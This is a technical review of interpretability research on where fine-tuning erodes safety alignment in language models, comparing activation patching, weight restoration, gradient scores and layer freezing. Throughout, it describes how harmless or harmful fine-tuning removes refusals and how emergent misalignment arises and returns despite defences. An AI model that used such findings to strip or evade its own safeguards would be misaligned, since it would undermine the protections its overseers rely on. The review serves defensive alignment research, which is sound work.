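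In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) call these operations an *activation graft* and a *parameter transplant*. They studied Pythia models early in training, when a model reading "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" tends to favour John over Mary. By the end of training, one attention head strongly lowers the score of the repeated name. They grafted that head's output from the fully trained model into the early model. In a separate experiment, they transplanted the head's fully trained weights, so that it computed a new output from the early model's own states.

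The transplant closed 35.3% of the gap between the early and final models at 160 million parameters, 67.9% at 410 million and 40.5% at one billion. The graft, reported for the two smaller models, raised the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 0.583 at 160 million parameters and 0.752 at 410 million. Those increases are about 13% and 20% of the same gaps, if the prompts were comparable. Both effects were specific to this head. Transplanting eight random heads closed at most 10.7% of the gap, and grafting a head with similarly large output changed the same score by 0.013 and −0.351.

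In this case, copying the weights had a larger effect than copying the output they had produced, so the size of an activation effect is a poor guide to the size of the corresponding weight effect. The reason may be that the transplanted head could respond to how strongly the early model favoured the wrong name, whereas the copied output was fixed in advance.

The two methods can also select different parts of a model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied single attention heads and MLP neurons from instruction-trained Llama models into their pre-trained counterparts, and measured how much each copy moved an internal state towards the one associated with following an instruction. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, copying activations selected attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights selected neurons in early layers, with little overlap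 between the two selections. Disabling the heads quickly ruined performance, but restoring them alone recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal, which the middle heads collect and pass on. Their choice of outcome may exaggerate how early the source is, because they measured the internal state at a layer in the middle or later part of the network, so no layer after that point could count as a source. They analysed the later layers separately, by their effect on the model's output. But their caution about activation patching applies generally, since a large effect from patching a component doesn't show that training wrote the difference into that component's own weights.

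### Evidence for damage near the output

Guo and colleagues argued that harmless fine-tuning stops refusals by disrupting the last layer. They found that examples with little gradient conflict still break alignment, and proposed that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but that this detection no longer leads to a refusal. They support this with curvature measurements, a reading of the intermediate states and an activation patching experiment.

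The curvature measurement uses *Fisher sharpness*. For one weight matrix, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed response $i$, such as a refusal. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

High sharpness means that a small change to the matrix, in the worst direction, would strongly affect the probability of those responses. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's result into the residual stream. The sharpness for science answers, measured in a model they had first trained on science questions, rose by a factor of only 1.2. In the middle layers, the sharpness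 for refusals fell.

This shows where refusals became more sensitive to further changes, which may not be where the harmful changes occurred. A model can have high sharpness and still refuse harmful requests. Before the extra safety training, the original Llama model's sharpness was roughly 100 times higher in most layers, yet it complied with only 6.2% of harmful requests.

Some of the increase may also come from the lost refusals. The gradient for a fixed response grows as the response becomes less probable. For a single token with probability $p$, the sharpness is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$ if nothing else changes, so a fall in $p$ from 90% to 66.5% would raise it 11.2 times. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the sharpness in the middle layers too. Measuring the sharpness on responses that are equally probable under the fine-tuned and aligned models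 would remove the problem.

Guo and colleagues read intermediate states with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state after an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. They then calculated a *margin* by subtracting the highest score of any compliance token from the highest score of any refusal token. A positive margin means that the top refusal token scores higher than the top compliance token. They used the Llama version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

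In the aligned checkpoint, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. In the fine-tuned checkpoint, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and stayed higher. This is reasonable evidence that the model kept some information that favours refusal, and it fits their finding that training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. But if compliance was already rising earlier, some of the change probably happened before the last layer. The logit lens can't show exactly where, because it can misread early states when it applies an output matrix that was trained only on final ones.

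In the patching experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the whole residual state at the position where the model predicts the first token of its response. They then measured the final margin at the same position. This is a sensible outcome for this model, whose opening words largely determine whether it refuses. They define the effect of patching layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar m^{(\ell)} - \bar m^{\text{recipient}}}{\bar m^{\text{donor}} - \bar m^{\text{recipient}}},$$

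where $\bar m$ is the average margin over the prompts and $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is its value after the patch. This is the recovery fraction, with the margin as the score.

The effect grew with depth and was largest at the last layer, where copying the aligned model's state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying the fine-tuned model's state into the aligned model made the aligned model's margin negative, though Guo and colleagues only plot this result and don't give a number. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

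### Why the last layer always has the largest effect

The result at the last layer would have been almost the same wherever the damage was, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it. If these were identical in the two checkpoints, a patched model would reproduce the donor's output exactly, and the effect would be 1. Full fine-tuning can change them slightly, which may be why Guo and colleagues measured 0.969. The reversed margin has the same explanation, since a last-layer state that favours compliance in the donor should also favour it in the aligned model.

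At the input end of the network, the two checkpoints have nearly the same vector for the same token, so patching there has almost no effect. The curve therefore has to climb from about 0 to about 1, regardless of which layers fine-tuning damaged.

A similar curve appears without fine-tuning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) patched states between two contexts for the same ambiguous word, within a single model. It then measured the share of the model's ten most probable next tokens that matched those from the donor context. In one direction, this share rose from 0.28 when patching early layers to 0.73 for middle layers and 0.95 for late layers.

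A four-layer model shows what could distinguish the possible causes. The patch and the measurement are both at the final token of the prompt, and each row supposes that fine-tuning did damage in only one place:

| Place of the damage | Effect of patching the whole state after layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Layer whose own output repairs the model | Layer whose restored weights repair the model |
|---|---|---|---|
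| Layer 2, at the final token | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 2, at an earlier token that layer 3 reads | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 4, at the final token | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |

The last layer has an effect of 1 in every row. The increase from one layer to the next is more informative, because it shows where the difference reaches the final token. But when the damage is at an earlier token, both the increase and the layer's own output point to layer 3, whose weights never changed. Only restoring weights finds the damaged layer in every row. (Real models are less tidy. Later layers may respond to the repaired signal, and several layers may do overlapping damage.)

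Guo and colleagues didn't patch a layer's own output or restore any weights. They plot the effect for each layer but give a number only for the last one, and the number for the layer before it matters more. If patching the state after the second-to-last layer had an effect of 0.9, the last layer would add little. An effect of 0.3 would mean the fine-tuned last layer was failing to produce a refusal even when the state it received at the final token was aligned. They describe the effect as becoming dominant at the last layer, which suggests a sizeable jump there. That would be evidence that something goes wrong in that layer, although its attention part might be reading damaged states at earlier tokens.

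A small experiment could measure how much the last layer's own weights contribute. The researcher would take the states entering the last layer in each checkpoint, at every token, and pass them through both versions of that layer, using the same output matrix throughout. Suppose the margin is +6 with aligned states in the aligned layer and −4 with fine-tuned states in the fine-tuned layer. If aligned states give +5 in the fine-tuned layer, and fine-tuned states give −3 in the aligned layer, the layer's weights account for only one of the ten points lost. If those two results are swapped, the weights account for nine. The experiment requires no training and only two runs per prompt beyond the unmodified ones.

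### Evidence for the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used activation patching on a different pair of models and found the largest effects in the middle. The donor was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the recipient was Llama-3.2-1B, its pre-trained version, which has 16 layers. The test used 80 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless response in each pair. For every prompt, Chaudhury computed

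$$\log p(\text{preferred response}) - \log p(\text{rejected response}),$$

then replaced one layer's states in the pre-trained model with those from the instruction-trained model and measured the change. Middle layers raised this preference score the most, while early and late layers had little effect.

Chaudhury also ran several controls:

- **Self-replacement.** Putting the pre-trained model's own states back into it changed almost nothing. This has to be so if the code works.
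- **Random states.** Replacing the states with random noise also had an average effect near zero, so not just any disturbance favours the preferred responses. But noise might make both responses very improbable and leave the difference between them small. States from the instruction-trained model on an unrelated prompt would be a better control.
- **Dose.** Mixing the two models' states in varying proportions raised the score more as the share from the instruction-trained model grew. The effect therefore doesn't depend on replacing the states completely.
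- **Reverse.** Putting states from the pre-trained model into the instruction-trained one changed little.

Chaudhury interprets the reverse result as a one-way flow of alignment information from the instruction-trained middle layers to the pre-trained model's output. A simpler interpretation is that the instruction-trained model doesn't need those middle-layer states, because its later layers can recreate the preference. In that case, the middle layers can supply the preference, but it isn't located only there.

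Chaudhury's regression analysis provides only weak support for a bottleneck at layer 8. It used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8, counting from 0, had a nonzero coefficient. But that coefficient was −0.18, so larger distances at that layer went with smaller gains. LASSO also tends to keep one of several closely related predictors and drop the others, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably closely related.

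The size of the effects is harder to explain. In a test on layer 9, the average effect was 160.3, or 161.6 when Chaudhury kept only the four strongest directions in the states. On a logarithmic scale, that changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of more than $10^{69}$. The patch may have made the rejected responses extremely improbable, for instance by inserting states from the preferred response while the model scored the rejected one, instead of giving the model a realistic preference. Reporting the change in each response's probability separately would show this. (The four directions hold about 15% of the variance according to the text and 98.6% according to the table, so it is also unclear how compact the effect is.)

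### Why the two studies name different depths

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Guo and colleagues | Chaudhury |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the models | 100 harmless fine-tuning examples | All of Meta's instruction training |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters, 32 layers | 1 billion parameters, 16 layers |
| Outcome | Refusal or compliance in the first token | Relative probability of two whole responses |
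| Patched states | Whole residual state at one position | One layer's states, at unspecified positions |
| Largest effect | Last layer | Middle layers |

The difference between the two studies' results could be due entirely to the models they used. Instruction training might build a preference in the middle layers, and a short fine-tuning run might later override it near the output. Both studies would then be right about depth, but only Guo and colleagues' result would concern alignment loss.

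Even in the same model, the depth at which patching has the largest effect could also depend on which outcome is measured and which positions are patched. If a researcher patches only the last token of the prompt, a patch at the last layer can change only the next token, because no later layer remains to carry the change to other positions. The patch will therefore have a large effect on a first-token score and a small one on the probability of a long response. A patch in the middle layers can influence every later token through attention, so it may change the probability of the long response much more. This could produce Chaudhury's peak in the middle layers even if those layers have no special role.

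If Chaudhury instead patched whole residual states at every token, the small effects in late layers would be puzzling. Patching the last layer would then give the pre-trained model almost exactly the instruction-trained model's score, so a small effect there would mean that the two models' scores hardly differed before patching. In that case, the large effects in the middle layers would mean that patching moved the pre-trained model's score far past the instruction-trained model's.

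*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case of such overshooting. The study patched states in both directions between the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on a task that used summaries of textbooks. The pre-trained Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Patching fine-tuned states into the pre-trained model at layer 12, at the tokens after the text, lowered its score to −0.48, a drop almost twice as large as the difference between the two versions.

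The same experiment shows that one pair of checkpoints can seem to differ in its early or its middle layers, depending on which tokens the researcher patches. In Apertus, patching fine-tuned states at the text tokens transferred 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12 and nothing from layer 14 onwards, presumably because later tokens had already received the relevant information from the text. In the reverse direction, patching pre-trained states at the tokens after the text fully restored the pre-trained model's score at layers 14 to 20. In OLMo 2, patching the text tokens transferred nothing at any layer.

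*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes an experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu on a model that had become misaligned again despite a defence used during training. Inserting the original model's states at the prompt tokens also reduced misalignment most when it was done in the earlier layers. As before, early patches give later layers more opportunity to use the repaired states, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the misalignment in the earlier layers.

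*KV-Cache Patching* copies the keys and values, the stored results that attention uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For learned conventions and dispositions, such as giving terse answers, copying the fine-tuned model's keys and values for the prompt into the original model was enough to produce the behaviour. Learned capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. If refusal behaves like a disposition, patching the prompt may transfer most of it. If not, a patch at the first token could change the opening of a response while the fine-tuned weights still determine the rest.

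A fair comparison of depths would therefore use one pair of checkpoints and vary one choice at a time. With Guo and colleagues' models, a researcher could patch each layer twice, once at the final prompt token and once at all prompt tokens, and score both the first token and the complete response each time. The researcher could then restore each layer's weights and rerun the same prompts to check whether any layer where patching had the largest effect is also one whose update stopped the refusals.

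## Do correlational scores pick the same layers as interventions?

Gradient scores and maps of changed internal states could save much of the work of restoring layers if they picked out the same layers that restoration does. A few studies have computed such a score and run an intervention on the same network, so the two rankings can be compared. They cover small transformers, an image classifier, typing errors and emergent misalignment. No published study appears to make this comparison for gradient conflict in a language model that has lost alignment.

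### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two layer rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. It is 1 when two scores put the layers in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. For $n$ independent items, $|\rho|$ must exceed about $1.96/\sqrt{n-1}$ to be significant at the 5% level. With 32 layers, that is about 0.35.

The true bar is higher because neighbouring layers tend to have similar scores, so 32 layers provide fewer than 32 independent comparisons. A common approximation for the effective number is

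$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - r_1 r_2}{1 + r_1 r_2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations between neighbouring layers on each score. If both are 0.8, the 32 layers count as only about seven, and the correlation must exceed about 0.79.

Two layer scores will also correlate strongly if both rise towards the output, even if they have nothing else in common, and many layer scores do rise this way. Billa found that internal states changed more towards the output in nearly every fine-tuning run. A simple check is to subtract the depth trend from each score and correlate what remains.

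Noise has the opposite effect and makes real agreement look weaker. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation between two independent measurements of it. The observed correlation between two scores is roughly the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, two scores that agree perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.59. Restoration scores are especially noisy when the model has lost little alignment. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the prompts in half, ranking the layers on each half, and correlating the two rankings.

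A developer who plans to restore five layers also cares more about the top five than about the whole order. Two unrelated rankings of 32 layers have an average of 0.8 layers in common in their top fives. They share three or more about 2% of the time, so an overlap of three would be reasonable evidence of agreement, again if the layers were independent.

Repeating the whole comparison in separate training runs avoids most of these difficulties. Each run gives one correlation, and the researcher can test whether the average correlation differs from zero without assuming anything about neighbouring layers. The researcher would still need to account separately for a depth trend common to all the runs.

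### Gradient size and the effect of removing a component

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with an intervention in transformers small enough to test every part. The models had four layers and learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers. Ye then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model has 20 components, made up of 16 attention heads and four MLP parts, and each component received two scores:

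- **Gradient size** is the average norm of the task loss gradient for the component's weights, adjusted for how many weights it has.
- **Ablation effect** is the fall in accuracy when the component's average output replaces its actual output.

The two rankings agreed well on reversal, where their correlation averaged 0.72 over nine models and ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. On sorting, the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten models, with one model at 0.00 and another at −0.18. Replacing outputs with zeros instead of averages gave similar results, with correlations of 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

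With 20 components, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be significant. All nine reversal models exceed this threshold, but only three of the ten sorting models do. The average correlation for the sorting models is still above zero, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.45. Gradient size therefore gives some information about which components matter for sorting, but too little to choose them reliably.

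Much of the disagreement between the gradient and ablation rankings depended on layer depth. Ye calls a component a *Hidden Hero* if it ranks at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and a *Gradient Bloat* if it ranks at least six places lower. Of the 40 last-layer heads in the ten sorting models, 17 were Heroes and none were Bloats. In the second layer, one of the 40 heads was a Hero and 21 were Bloats. The average gradient norm in these models fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the fourth, so a gradient ranking may favour early layers because gradients are larger there.

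Ye's other explanation is redundancy. Removing one Bloat head from a sorting model reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing a model's Bloat heads together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio compares removing a whole group with removing one average head. The models had about 3.5 Bloat heads each, so if the joint test removed all of them, the individual effects would add up to about 11 points. The actual loss was about four times that.

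That is still a large interaction, and it partly supports the gradient ranking. Removing the top two Bloats from a sorting model lowered performance by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the top two Heroes, although results varied widely between models. When components were removed in pairs, those with large gradients tended to be more important. The gradient ranking looked worst when Ye removed one component at a time, which is also when a restoration test is most likely to miss overlapping damage.

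These results bear only indirectly on alignment loss. A layer can have large gradients for both the task and alignment without the two conflicting, so gradient size doesn't establish conflict. Ablation also differs from restoration because it removes a component instead of undoing a change to it.

### Testing a gradient score against every alternative

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, used gradient size to choose which parts of an image classifier to retrain to reduce its errors. The network, a ResNet-18, has seven groups of layers, and the method picks the three with the largest gradients on misclassified images. An earlier version of the paper reported that this selection worked. Pasichnyk then retrained all 35 possible sets of three groups, and the chosen set ranked 11th, which a random choice would match or beat 31% of the time.

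The score was better at identifying layers to avoid. Sets that included the top-ranked group corrected a net 6.2 errors on average, while sets without it added 1.4. Retraining groups from the bottom of the ranking did the most harm, adding as many as 20 errors. These averages are less reliable than they look, because the 35 sets share the same seven groups and all come from one kind of network. Comparing all 35 sets is still a good design to copy, because the chosen set beat 24 of the other 34 and could easily have looked successful against only one or two of them.

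### Three measures of responsibility for typing errors

Labiosa and colleagues compared three layer rankings in full-sized language models. They studied failures caused by typing errors and similar noise in the prompt, so the model's weights were the same in the clean and noisy conditions. For each layer, they measured:

- **Sensitivity**, which is 1 minus the cosine between the layer's average internal states on the clean and noisy versions of a prompt.
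- **Causality**, which is the share of failed prompts that the model gets right when the clean state at that layer replaces the noisy one.
- **Repair capacity**, which is the gain in accuracy on noisy prompts from training a small LoRA adapter in a five-layer window centred on that layer.

The table gives the rank correlations between these measures. The ceiling is the share of failures fixed by copying clean states at every layer.

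| Model | Ceiling | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 100% | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

Only the two models with a ceiling above 80% support a causal reading. In both, restoring clean states helped least at the layers that the noise disturbed most. In Llama-3, for example, the disturbance grew with depth, but restoring clean states helped most at layer 1 and did not help after layer 8.

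This disagreement is real, but it may be weak evidence about individual layers. Patching early layers tends to have more effect anyway, and in a model like Llama-3 the disturbance grows with depth. These opposite trends are enough to produce a strong negative correlation. The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to explain, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its disturbance as large in the early layers and then partly absorbed, which should make both measures highest early on. The two findings seem compatible only if the early spike covers very few layers and the disturbance then grows slowly.

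The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-values below 0.001 would normally indicate. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for similarity between neighbouring layers, each correlation has an effective sample of only three to five layers. With five independent layers, only a perfect rank correlation is significant at the 5% level, and with four, even a perfect one is not significant. They calculated the p-values by resampling blocks of five neighbouring layers, but a 32-layer model has only about six such blocks. They acknowledge the small effective sample and rely more on the pattern across several experiments than on any one coefficient.

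The most useful of those experiments trained adapters in different windows and measured the change in accuracy on noisy mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Layers with the adapter (counting from 0) | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 | −4.0 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | not tested | −7.8 |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
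| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −9.9 | −13.6 |

Nearly every adapter made the model worse, and the last window was the best in all three models. Labiosa and colleagues argue that a change to an early layer disturbs everything after it, and they confirmed that early adapters altered the later states on clean prompts more than late adapters did. They conclude that the layers that patching picks out are the worst places for an adapter. The table supports only the weaker claim that patching did not find good places for one. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, but the adapters there lost only about one point, compared with 5.3 in layers 10 to 14.

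Labiosa and colleagues also tested a gradient score on Qwen, a model they had not used to fit it. In the first three models, the size of the task gradient had correlated with how well adapters worked, positively in Phi-3.5 and negatively in Llama-3 and Mistral. They combined this score with a measure of how many directions each weight matrix uses and predicted that layers 8 to 11 would be the best window in Qwen, but that window was the worst. They had fitted the prediction rule to results from the evaluation that cut responses short, so bad data may partly explain the failure.

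### Features that changed most and features that caused misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, make the closest comparison involving lost alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Afterward, 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, up from none. They then looked for the internal features behind this change using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Theirs had about 131,000 features for the state after layer 20 of 32.

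They chose 20 features in three steps:

1. Take the 250 features whose activity rose most during fine-tuning and the 250 whose activity fell most.
2. Push the original model's states along each feature to see whether it becomes misaligned, and push the misaligned model's states the other way to see whether it recovers. Keep the 80 or so features with the strongest effects.
3. For each of these, find the strongest push that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 features that work best at that strength.

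Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of the 20 features moved in its harmful direction. A moderate penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times stronger reduced them to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the model trained on bad advice in other fields or on insecure code. Across six domains, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4.1%.

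For comparison, they penalised 20 random features, which did not reduce misalignment, and the 20 features whose activity had changed most, which reduced it only partly and much less than the screened set did. The amount of change was therefore informative, but many of the features that changed most were not causing the misalignment. The screened features also came from the 500 that had changed most, so they used a score that is quick to compute to narrow the search and interventions to make the final selection. The same approach might work for layers, with a gradient score used to select ten candidates and restoration tests used to choose between them. However, the gradient score could exclude an important layer, as a gradient ranking would have excluded many of Ye's Hidden Heroes.

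All of these features belong to one layer, so the result doesn't rank layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the procedure at the last layer, where the penalty worked much less well. For that layer they had to use an autoencoder built for the pre-trained model, which may explain some of the difference.

Even the causally chosen features did not account for every way the model could become misaligned. With longer training, misaligned answers gradually returned, reaching about 32% after two passes through the data in one run. The penalty stayed near zero, so the 20 features remained suppressed. Freezing layers 21 to 32 did not prevent the return either. But replacing the state after layer 20 with the original model's state at every generated token eliminated misaligned answers. The later layers could not produce these answers from the original model's states, so the answers depended on a change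 that fine-tuning made in layer 20 or earlier.

Repeating the search on this model found new features at layer 20 whose average effect was about 60% of the original set's. Penalising a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower during long training. The first screening had found features that caused misalignment in the original run, but the model could learn to use others.

### When one intervention doesn't predict another

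Choosing layers with one kind of intervention doesn't guarantee that a repair using another kind will succeed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed this for factual knowledge in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with *causal tracing*. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies clean internal states back into a few neighbouring MLP layers to see where the answer returns. They also edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer.

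If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where such edits are usually made, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

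Those two percentages make tracing look less useful than it is. The editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task closely resembled it.

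Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit would then be poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The same objection applies to alignment repairs that train new weights. It applies less to a restoration test, which has much less freedom to override damage in other layers.

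Lee and colleagues asked the same question about refusals. They trained six aligned models on 100 harmful examples each, which almost eliminated refusals. They then replaced each fine-tuned model's state at one layer with the aligned model's state, for the prompt and every generated token. Refusals returned abruptly when the patched layer reached a certain depth, about layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. If that depth marked the part of the model worth protecting, freezing all the layers up to it should have preserved refusals in a new fine-tuning run.

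Freezing layers 0 to 17 did not preserve Llama's refusals. After training, it refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before, and none of the other five models refused more than 3%. The layers where patching restored Llama's refusals moved to 27 and 28. They had to move above layer 17, because the frozen layers were identical in both models and patching them would change nothing. The more important result is that the remaining layers could learn to comply with harmful requests.

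Lee and colleagues also froze the "safety layers" that Li and colleagues had reported in four other models. The models refused between 0% and 19% of harmful requests, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. This doesn't contradict the earlier success with those layers, because Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 openly harmful examples, while Li and colleagues had used ordinary instruction data or data with a hidden trigger.

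Locating the refusals still helped somewhat. The frozen Llama kept refusing after training on ten harmful examples, but had stopped by 25. When 5 of 100 examples were harmful, it refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, and when 15 were harmful, it refused 8% to 14%. Even with 100 harmful examples, freezing made answers safer by Llama-Guard's rating. In OLMo-2-13B, for instance, 23% to 63% of answers were unsafe across three runs, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere had almost no effect. The results with few harmful examples are probably the better guide to harmless fine-tuning, since the model is under less pressure to find another way to comply.

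### The missing direct test

A direct test would use gradient conflict to choose which layers to restore in a model that had lost its refusals, and compare the results with those from restoring random and norm-matched sets. Ding and colleagues came closest, but they were recovering mathematical ability and chose neurons by their final weight changes, not by gradients. CAST uses gradient conflict to limit the side effects of safety training, and the audit by Jiang, Luo and colleagues measured conflict in models that had not been aligned. The score in *SLDR* is signed, like gradient conflict, but it doesn't use gradients, and the repair doesn't restore earlier weights.

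Lee and colleagues' models would be convenient for the direct test because each aligned checkpoint has fine-tuned counterparts from three training runs. Researchers would still need to compute gradients at the aligned checkpoints, then build and score the hybrids. Because the main fine-tuning data was entirely harmful, the test would also need models that stopped refusing after harmless training, where conflict is weaker and may predict the damaged layers less accurately.
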